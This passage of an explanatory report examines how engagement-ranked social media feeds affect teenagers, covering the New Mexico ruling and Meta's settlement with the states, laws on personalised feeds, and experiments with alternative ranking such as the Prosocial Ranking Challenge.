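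TikTok replied that the accounts did not behave like real users. This is fair, since few teenagers like every such video they see. The researchers also used only a handful of accounts for half an hour each, and counted videos about recovery together with harmful ones. But a girl who is already worried about her weight might well pause on the same videos.

In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of teenagers who used Instagram. Posts related to eating disorders and body image made up 10.5% of what teenagers saw if they often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Meta's researchers said this did not prove that the posts caused the bad feelings, because unhappy teenagers may look for such posts. The company said the study showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences.

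Even if the teenagers sought out the first few posts, a feed that then shows them more could worsen an existing problem. The audits and the internal study are decent evidence that vulnerable teenagers can see a concentration of harmful material, but neither measured how many became ill as a result.

### How recommending accounts can help predators

Social networks recommend posts, and also accounts similar to those a user already follows. This helps a climber find other climbers, but if an adult follows a lot of 13-year-old girls, the software will suggest more of them, even without any information about the adult's motives. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told the New Mexico court that for a user interested in little girls, the product would be "really good at connecting you with little girls".

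Meta's internal tests in June 2019 found that people who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar accounts and saw photos of teenagers in Instagram's Explore tab, according to a finding quoted in a ruling by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court. An internal document from the same month reported that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults Meta's own staff suspected of seeking sexual contact with children. The ruling gives no equivalent figure for other adults, so we can't tell from the 26% alone how strongly the system steered suspected groomers towards teenagers.

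In an October 2020 chat, a Meta employee wrote that "People You May Know", a feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. Judge Bryan Biedscheid's ruling does not explain how the employee got this figure, and a remark in a chat is weaker evidence than a test. The judge nevertheless concluded that these recommendations did more than anything else on Meta's platforms to enable grooming and sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish a victim's intimate images.

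Offenders can also find children without recommendations, by searching for them, meeting them in a game or getting their names from other victims. The state's own representative testified that criminals use Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion. Meta has also changed its products since 2019. Its Teen Accounts limit who can contact users under 18, and the judge accepted that the company had made significant improvements while the case was under way. Meta says that it works to keep people safe and has been open about how hard it is to find and remove bad actors (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

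This harm has the clearest link to ranking of all the harms to young people covered here. Documents show what the system recommended and to whom, but not how many children an offender went on to abuse after such a recommendation. The solution is to stop suggesting children's accounts to adult strangers, and ordinary users would lose very little.

### What the New Mexico court found about mental health

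On 6 August 2026 Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among young people in New Mexico. Meta has said it will appeal. The main statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science who testified for the state. Ward used a 2023 survey of the state's school students, together with published research, to estimate how many problems would not exist without social media:

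| Problem among young people in New Mexico | Share Ward attributed to social media |
|---|---|
| At least one mental health concern (ages 11 to 17) | 21% |
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |
| Disordered eating (middle school students only) | 40% |

The 21% refers to young people who already have a problem. Among all those aged 11 to 17, Ward's estimate is one in ten.

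Epidemiologists call this kind of figure an attributable fraction. In its simplest form it is:

attributable fraction = (overall rate − rate among people not exposed) ÷ overall rate

In the invented example above, 20% of all teenagers were depressed, compared with 16.4% of those who were not heavy users, which gives (20 − 16.4) ÷ 20, or 18%. A correlation that accounts for less than 1% of the variation can therefore produce a figure close to Ward's if social media causes the whole difference between heavy users and other teenagers. If it causes only half, and the rest exists because unhappy teenagers use social media more, the figure falls to 9%.

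The estimate therefore depends on how well Ward separated cause from correlation. Ward adjusted for other influences that the survey recorded and gave priority to published studies with strong designs. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the depression or the heavy use came first, and Ward could not adjust for influences that the survey missed. The estimate also covers all social media, not just Meta's platforms. According to a 2024 Pew survey that the court cites, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram. Meta's share must therefore be smaller than 21%, and the share due to its ranking must be even smaller.

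Meta's expert Justin McCrary criticised Ward's analysis, but Judge Biedscheid found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete. Three other experts for Meta said that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including the testimony of teachers and a child psychiatrist. He also remarked that the three do not regularly treat patients. Treating patients helps a doctor recognise depression but does not help much in working out what caused a change across a whole population.

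Unlike a scientist, a judge can order a company to hand over internal documents and hear lawyers cross-examine each side's experts. But a judge has to reach a decision on the evidence the parties present, and the legal test of cause required only that Meta's conduct be a significant link in bringing about the harm, which could have several causes. Biedscheid also said he would have found harm highly probable even without the percentages, because of how Meta designed its products. The ruling is a good source for what Meta knew and what the experts said, but it is not an independent scientific result, and it does not make the 21% any more certain than Ward's data and assumptions allow.

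The ruling is even less informative about which feature causes the harm. Biedscheid found that recommendations can draw teenagers into harmful "rabbit holes", but he considered them together with infinite scroll, notifications and like counts. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features are most harmful. She expects the evidence on any single feature to look weak because the features act in combination. She also says vulnerable children are more susceptible to them.

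Biedscheid also found that Meta's platforms provide a valuable service to many people in New Mexico. They help people keep in touch with friends and family, follow the news, learn, and find customers for small businesses. They can matter most to members of marginalised groups who have no supportive, or even safe, community nearby. In a Pew survey of teenagers cited by Haidt and Rausch, 74% said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported. Some of these benefits depend on recommendations, since a gay teenager in a small town may not know anyone to follow until the app suggests someone.

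## What have courts and regulators made companies change?

Courts and regulators have so far made companies change other features more than ranking. In 2026 Meta lost two jury trials over harm to young people and then agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion. It must limit how long American teenagers use Facebook and Instagram and hide like counts from them by default, but it can still rank their feeds by predicted engagement unless they opt out. Lawmakers in California, New York, the European Union and China have gone further by requiring companies to let users opt out of personalised feeds or to switch those feeds off for minors.

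### Two legal obstacles in the United States

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of what other people post there. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post but not Facebook. In New Mexico's courts, a company is immune if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and somebody else provided that information. The outcome of lawsuits about design mostly depends on the second condition.

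Plaintiffs answer that a product's design is the company's own conduct. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court relied on several earlier cases that accepted this argument, including *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that showed how fast the user was travelling, and parents sued after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead because Snap could have removed the filter without editing anyone's messages.

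Ranking is a harder case than a speed filter because changing it changes which posts people see. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), one court held that recommending other people's posts is part of publishing them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another court let some claims proceed against TikTok for recommending a "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died copying it. The judges reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, and that Section 230 protects companies only from liability for other people's expression.

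If a feed is the company's own speech, Section 230 may not shield the company from a lawsuit, but the First Amendment might. The First Amendment protects a company's expression from the government, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court said this includes a platform's choices about which posts to remove or demote. The Court did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of the company's own.

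### The jury verdicts

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June. The sum hardly matters to Meta, which took in $6 million about every 13 minutes in the second quarter. The verdict matters more as an indication of how other juries might decide the thousands of similar claims, although it does not bind the courts that will hear them.

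The same month, the New Mexico jury decided whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. It found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. The judge had told the jurors to count people under 18 who used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The penalty therefore depended on how many young people were misled, not how many became ill. Claims like this largely avoid the Section 230 problem because they concern a company's statements about its own product rather than other people's posts.

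### What the New Mexico judge ordered, and what he refused

After a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. He rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the state was suing over the design of the platforms rather than particular posts. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, including $420 million for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years and reduced the amount further because other companies share responsibility. The fund and the jury's penalty total $942 million, or about a day and a half of Meta's revenue.

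The order also changes Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, except for urgent alerts and messages from people the user is connected to. It must hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and limit each teenager to 90 hours a month across both apps.

Biedscheid found that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops, but he ordered no changes to the design of the algorithms, to autoplay or to infinite scroll.

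One of his reasons was that the state's requests about the algorithm were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". It is much harder to check whether Meta's feed gives enough weight to a teenager's well-being than whether Meta sent a notification at 11 p.m. At the trial, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had suggested that Meta could optimise for educational goals or ask users more often what they value. These are sensible aims for an engineering team, but a judge could not easily tell whether Meta had met them.

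Biedscheid also thought the changes would interfere too much with Meta's business. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but not to shut down. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the posts and adverts as the factory's product and the harm to children as its pollution. He said the state's proposals would amount to putting the factory in receivership. He also worried that restricting only Meta could damage it and send teenagers to other companies that use the same features but were not part of the case. The experiments on quitting social media give this concern some support, since adults who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps.

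The last reason was legal. Biedscheid thought ordering Meta to change its algorithm would probably violate both the First Amendment and Section 230, because it would directly alter how Meta displays other people's posts. This can be reconciled with the conclusion that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability for its design. The judge could look at all the features together to find Meta liable, but an order has to specify a change, and any change to ranking moves some posts up and others down.

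Vagueness is the easiest objection for a future plaintiff to fix, by asking for a specific rule. Facebook once cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and a court could check compliance with a rule like that by looking at the value model. A ban on using predicted viewing time to rank teenagers' feeds would be equally clear. Neither rule would answer the objections about speech and competition.

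The order does change recommendations in one respect, by barring Meta from recommending an under-18's account to any adult not already connected to it. This addresses the best-documented way Meta's software helped predators. The rule removes some accounts from the candidates without changing how the others are scored, so it is much simpler to write and test than a rule about what a feed should rank highly.

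For the rest, Biedscheid relied on informing users. For their first 30 days, all new users under 18 must see a daily screen on topics such as safe use, how "rabbit holes" work and how to reset the algorithm. This respects users' choices but may not achieve much. The bedtime reminders on the Chinese video app backfired. Plain information screens may work better than those celebrity videos, but the result is a reason to test the screens before relying on them.

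The order lasts five years. Meta has said it will appeal. If it does and also posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Later in August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial before a federal jury in Oakland. Meta settled less than ten days after the trial began. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

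About $12 billion of the $17.1 billion is guaranteed. Payments run for up to ten years, so if Meta spread the guaranteed part evenly, it would pay about 0.5% of its current revenue each year. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar restrictions and comparable payments. Meta would then also have to lengthen the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. This condition partly answers Biedscheid's worry about competition, because it gives the states a financial reason to pursue the other companies. It also suits Meta, which would rather not be the only company that shuts teenagers out of its apps.

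Under the settlement, teenagers will generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. That is about 60 hours a month, a third less than the New Mexico limit. The daily limit also prevents teenagers from spending nine hours a day on Instagram for the first ten days of the month, which New Mexico's monthly limit allows. Meta must also limit notifications at night, hide like and reaction counts by default, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and prompt teenagers to take breaks.

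The settlement will let teenagers switch to a chronological feed that is not personalised, but the ranked feed will remain the default. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that this option would help combat compulsive use. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objected that the deal relies too much on parents and leaves in place the default algorithms that keep children on the apps. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the deal does not address infinite scroll either.

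A company can agree to terms that a court might have no power to impose on it. This may be why the states obtained a chronological option while New Mexico obtained no change to the feed. It is also why asking a court to approve these terms does not mean Meta has admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design, though Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues that it does. If another company refuses to settle, the states will still have to overcome Section 230 and the First Amendment.

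The court entered the settlement on 26 August, which gave Meta six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The deadline is therefore late February 2027, and nobody can yet say whether the changes help. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. New Mexico's order has no monitor, but Meta must file public progress reports twice a year and keep its data library open to researchers approved by universities.

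The settlement does not end the lawsuits that individuals and school districts have brought. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta may succeed in moving the industry towards strict age checks, but expects the settlement to do little to stop the other cases.

### Laws against personalised feeds for minors

A 2024 California law, SB 976, bars platforms from giving minors, without a parent's verifiable consent, an "addictive feed", meaning a stream of posts chosen based on their past behaviour. Meta, TikTok and YouTube each asked a federal court to block key parts of the law, and Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026.

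The companies relied on *Moody*, arguing that choosing what to show a teenager is a form of speech. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Davila distinguished content moderation from personalisation. Davila wrote that a platform makes a value judgement when it bans posts about self-harm, but that showing someone cat videos doesn't tell them cats are good, because the software has only predicted that they will watch. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

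The mirror comparison works best for a feed that only predicts behaviour, a kind the Supreme Court did not rule on in *Moody*. Real feeds also involve choices about what to promote. Facebook, for example, stopped rewarding angry reactions partly because of the posts they promoted. Companies can present such choices as editorial judgement, and the more of them a feed contains, the stronger the argument that it is protected speech. The mirror comparison could also help companies in other lawsuits. If a feed only reflects users' interests and conveys no message of the company's own, the reasoning in *Anderson* becomes harder to apply, and Section 230 may protect the feed.

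Davila ruled one day before Biedscheid, and the two judges took different views of the First Amendment, partly because they were considering different proposals. California's rule applies to the whole industry and gives companies a fairly clear test, whereas New Mexico wanted a court to redesign one company's algorithms. Davila also decided only that the companies were unlikely to win, so his ruling is not a final decision on the law.

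Judges have also disagreed about hiding like counts. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of SB 976 stand but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because the rule restricted a particular kind of information. Biedscheid ordered Meta to hide like counts, partly because he thought they had little to do with content.

| | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states | California's SB 976 |
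|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Meta | Meta | All platforms the law covers |
| Personalised feed for minors | Unchanged | On, but teenagers can switch it off | Off unless a parent consents |
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, none from midnight to 6 a.m. | One hour a day on the default feed |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden by default | Rule blocked by an appeals court |

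SB 976 restricts personalisation, not engagement-optimised ranking as such. A platform could still show every teenager in California the posts that get the most clicks, because that list would not depend on any one person's behaviour. Removing personalisation might reduce the promotion of extreme articles, as simulations by D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest. But popular posts would keep gaining clicks from being ranked highly, and a feed that is the same for everyone would be worse at finding posts about a teenager's hobby.

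New York passed a similar law in 2024, the SAFE for Kids Act. Platforms will need a parent's consent before they give anyone under 18 a personalised feed or send them notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. The law was written to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finished the detailed rules, which she proposed in September 2025.

All of these measures depend on knowing who is a minor. By 2027, SB 976 will require platforms to assess users' ages, and the settlement gives Meta a year to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making Meta's platforms safe but found he could do little about it, because a federal privacy law restricts collecting data from children under 13. Meta would need that data to train software to recognise them. He adopted Meta's own proposals on age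 checks, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient".

### The European Union and China

The EU's Digital Services Act requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer both adults and minors at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The rule covers online shops and search engines as well as social networks. A chronological feed or a list of the most popular posts in a country meets the requirement.

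A company can comply with such a rule and still make the option tiresome to use. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen the feed without profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember users' choices and make the option easier to reach. Meta said it would appeal.

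The European Commission also uses the act against addictive design, including design that affects adults. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a programme in the EU that gave people points for watching and liking videos. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's main app broke the law through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommendations. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission's suggestions include changes that Biedscheid thought he could not order. The EU has no equivalent of the First Amendment's strong limits on regulating companies' speech, and its law also applies to TikTok's large rivals.

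China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Companies must give people either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. They must also let users choose or delete the labels the software uses to describe them. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Companies are required to promote "mainstream values" as well, so the rules give the state, as well as users, more influence over feeds.

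### How many people switch?

There is little evidence on how many people use these options. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, about a quarter of participants had already chosen the chronological feed, which X puts in a tab at the top of its app. Fewer people would probably choose an option buried in a settings menu. The figure also comes from a survey sample of adults, so it may not apply to teenagers.

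A low figure would not prove that people are happy with the ranked feed, because they may not know about the alternative or may have tried a version that kept switching itself off. Still, switching might not benefit everyone who stays. Companies have a commercial reason to keep the option hard to find, because a chronological feed can reduce the time people spend in an app. But people do use controls when they are shown them, as most participants did with the time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

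This is why the default matters so much. If one teenager in ten changes the default setting, whichever it is, nine in ten would have a ranked feed under the settlement, compared with one in ten under a law that switches personalisation off by default.

### Objections to liability for design

Critics of the lawsuits argue that design cannot be separated from content. Infinite scroll only keeps people on an app if they want to see the posts, they say, so a jury that punishes a company for infinite scroll is really punishing it for those posts. Companies afraid of such verdicts might remove lawful material about depression or sex, including material that helps teenagers. Those who favour liability reply that a court can ask what the company would have to do to comply. Meta can stop notifications at midnight without looking at any posts, just as Snap could remove its speed filter. This is a good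 answer for notifications and time limits, but it is much less convincing for ranking, where the company has to decide which posts should move down.

Another objection is that lawsuits and age checks burden small services more than large ones. Meta can survive a $17 billion settlement, but the cost of defending one case could ruin a forum run by a few volunteers, even if the forum would have won. Section 230 protects such services mainly by letting judges dismiss weak claims early. If plaintiffs can avoid dismissal by describing a complaint about posts as a complaint about design, small services lose much of that protection. A company of Meta's size can also afford strict age checks more easily than a new competitor can, and these checks may require adults to give up their anonymity.

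Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by exempting small companies, as the EU does with its feed-choice duty. A small forum that lists posts by date also has no engagement-optimised feed for anyone to sue over. Lawsuits are less predictable than legislation because negligence law has no size threshold like the EU's 45 million users, and each jury decides what counts as a reasonable design. But Congress has not passed a national law on feeds, and the trials revealed internal documents that legislators and researchers had never seen.

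## Can ranking serve users better without driving them away?

Ranking can probably serve users somewhat better without driving many of them away. Facebook and YouTube found that demoting low-quality posts and videos reduced use somewhat at first but increased it later. In the largest test by outside researchers, alternative algorithms slightly reduced political hostility. Their users spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X, and reported slightly worse experiences overall. Most of the alternatives also require somebody to decide what a good post is.

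### How the alternatives change the score

A company can keep its value model and add terms to it. In simplified form:

score = engagement + a × survey + b × quality + c × bridging

Engagement is the usual weighted sum of predicted clicks, replies and other actions. The company chooses the weights a, b and c. The survey term is the predicted chance that this user would call the post worth their time. Quality is a score that is the same for every user, and it is low for spam or clickbait, for example. The bridging term is higher for posts that people on both sides of a divide value.

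Suppose a feed has two posts for a Democrat, with invented scores and ratings out of 5:

| | Engagement | Chance of "worth my time" | Democrats' rating | Republicans' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at Republicans | 0.40 | 30% | 5 | 1 |
| Explanation of a tax bill | 0.30 | 60% | 3 | 3 |

The insult ranks first on engagement alone. If the company adds the survey term with a weight of 0.5, the insult scores 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55 and the explanation scores 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60, so the explanation moves ahead. Averaging the two parties' ratings would give both posts a 3. A bridging system can instead use the lower rating, which is 1 for the insult and 3 for the explanation.

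User controls change scores only for the person who uses them. If someone asks for less football, football posts lose points in that person's feed. Long-term retention is mainly a way to test whether the weights are right. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) write in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that this is hard because a company can run only a few experiments that are large and long enough to measure retention, so it tries only a small share of the possible weights.

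### What companies have learned

Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop with 18 people from universities, a research institute and seven large platforms, and combined their accounts with published and leaked evidence. Several platforms had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the service and came back less often. At Twitter, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) gives this loss of use as the reason companies rank by engagement, so any alternative has to compete with a method that brings people back.

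Companies can sometimes raise retention by adding signals other than engagement to their ranking. Facebook removed some of the quality terms, including those against clickbait, when ranking posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

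Companies typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both cases, a test that short would have favoured the version that did worse in the end. Both illustrate a trade-off between short-term engagement and retention, but they are cases that companies published or insiders leaked. Nobody has published a full list of quality changes, including those that lost users for good.

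### Asking people what they value

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. It predicts other viewers' ratings from these answers, and holds some answers back to check the predictions. An employee quoted in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work* said the company sends out millions of surveys a month. YouTube says its system follows no set formula, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it gives these answers compared with ordinary watch time.

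Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. One said its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with their real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters, because "worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from very good ones.

Even weak predictions can be useful across millions of posts. When Facebook added the "worth your time" prediction to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, but there is no clear public evidence of this.

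### Telling the feed in words

Language models now let people describe what they want to see. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a feature that lists the topics the app has inferred a user likes and lets the user type in others to see more or less of. By June 2026 the feature covered the main feed, short videos and Explore. On Threads, users can post a public request that begins "Dear Algo", and their feed adjusts for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). These controls deal with topics, so they do little to help someone who wants to stop scrolling at midnight. Users also can't ask Instagram for fewer adverts, as Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* points out.

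*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes keeping users' instructions to the ranking system in effect over time. Users could see a log of their past instructions and make each one stronger or weaker. This would help people who keep clicking on things they would rather not see, because their instructions could override their clicks.

People may also need help working out what to ask for. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed users step by step about the feed they wanted. Users significantly preferred the resulting feeds to ones based on their own written descriptions. But Feng et al. (2025) note in *PILOT* that even when users can use plain language, they still have to specify a feed and check that it does what they meant.

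On most platforms, only a few per cent of users use any ranking control beyond following accounts. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Prompts and better placement increased use of one platform's controls as much as tenfold.

The few people who use controls can improve the feed for everyone else. Facebook found that people gave negative feedback about 0.5% as often as positive reactions. When it trained a model to predict dislikes and used the model in ranking, the share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%.

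### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative algorithms on real feeds around the 2024 American election. Their sample was 9,386 adults who had installed a browser extension that could reorder, add or remove posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the algorithms or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. They chose three of the algorithms through a competition and two themselves:

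- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
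- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The table shows the change compared with the control group. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and use is in minutes a day.

| Algorithm | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
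|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015* | −0.025* | −0.30* | −0.19* | +0.15* |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016* | −0.37 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020* | −0.064 | −0.46 | −0.14* | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011* | −0.010* | +0.06* | +0.01* | −0.51 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | −0.04* | +0.19* |
| All five pooled | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.37 | −0.20 | +0.32 |

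*Chance could explain this difference.

The pooled fall in affective polarisation was small, at about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move a typical person past about 1% of the population. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side narrowed by 1.5 degrees, compared with an average gap of about 40. That change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the index that includes it met the threshold. Roughly half of the narrowing came from people feeling less warm towards their own side, which is not obviously an improvement.

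The effect is similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found after ten days of re-ranking on X, so such effects may last as long as the feed stays changed. People also became slightly more trusting of others in general. Their well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change measurably.

The researchers had planned in advance to pool the five groups, which makes a small effect easier to detect. The pooled result shows that changes of this general kind can reduce polarisation, but it doesn't measure the effect of any single algorithm. Only two of the five algorithms had a significant effect on their own, and the experiment was too small to establish which was best.

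Pooling the five algorithms is more misleading for time spent. The pooled figures are almost identical to the combined figures for the two *Uprank Bridging* groups, probably because those groups started a month before the others and the statistical method compares people by start date. On X, the effects of the other three algorithms ranged from a rise of 0.36 minutes to a fall of 0.51, and they nearly cancel out. The 0.32-minute rise therefore probably describes two of the algorithms, not all five.

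*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, presents its results as good news for companies. This is fair for X but less so for Facebook. Facebook's loss of 0.37 minutes a day is only 22 seconds, but participants averaged less than six minutes a day there, so it amounts to about 7%. Meta boasted to investors about a 5% rise in time spent, so it is unlikely to consider a 7% fall trivial. Reddit's loss and X's gain were each about 11%.

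The extension worked only in the Chrome browser on computers. The researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but could not change or measure their phone use. This probably made the effect on polarisation look smaller, since participants still saw the ordinary ranking for part of the day. It also makes the time figures less reliable, because someone who left Facebook on a laptop might have opened it on a phone.

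Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the last survey in January 2025. The new rankings began at least two weeks after people signed up, so they can't have caused the early dropout. The treatment and control groups completed later surveys at similar rates, which makes it unlikely that dropout created the effect. But the results come from people willing to keep research software on their computers for months, and 62% of them were Democrats or leaned that way. Among people who had not been using X, the effect on polarisation was about half as large and no longer significant.

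The worse experiences came mainly from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Participants reported whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant, or that the algorithms needed more testing with users. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks the most promising of the five because it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience.

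The team expects that the effects would be larger if a platform used such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and journalists would adapt their posts to it, though they might only imitate what the software rewards.

### Feeds built by outsiders

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build feeds and lets users choose among them, so researchers can test rankings without a company's help. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The researchers, led by William Brady, randomly assigned each participant an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological one, or one that demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly.

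The engagement-ranked feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked feed did.

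This is good evidence about what engagement ranking does to a feed, because the researchers wrote the rules and assigned people at random. It is weaker evidence about whether X or Facebook would lose users, because Bluesky's users lean left and the researchers could imitate a large platform's formula but not the years of behavioural data behind it. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building feeds for Bluesky that anyone can try. If people choose these feeds themselves, their satisfaction will be weak evidence of how others would react, so the team would need to assign some users at random.

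*Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems and polarisation, found that studies of redesigned systems mostly examined what the systems recommended rather than the most important outcome, whether polarisation fell.

### The "Better Feeds" proposals

Moehring and colleagues argue in *Better Feeds* that the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones is a false one. They want lawmakers and companies to adopt three sets of rules, designed with American law in mind:

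- **Disclosure.** Platforms would publish the data and weights their rankings use, how they measure long-term value to users, and how they judge the teams that design the rankings.
- **Choices and defaults.** Users could easily switch between recommender systems, at least one of which would aim at long-term value. Minors would get such a system by default, or a non-personalised one if the company knew too little about what benefits them.
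- **Long experiments.** Platforms would always keep a "holdout" group of users who do not get design changes for at least 12 months. They would publish the overall results, and independent auditors would check them.

For other countries, the report adds that adults should also get a long-term default, and that platforms should measure harm to vulnerable groups and publish samples of what people see.

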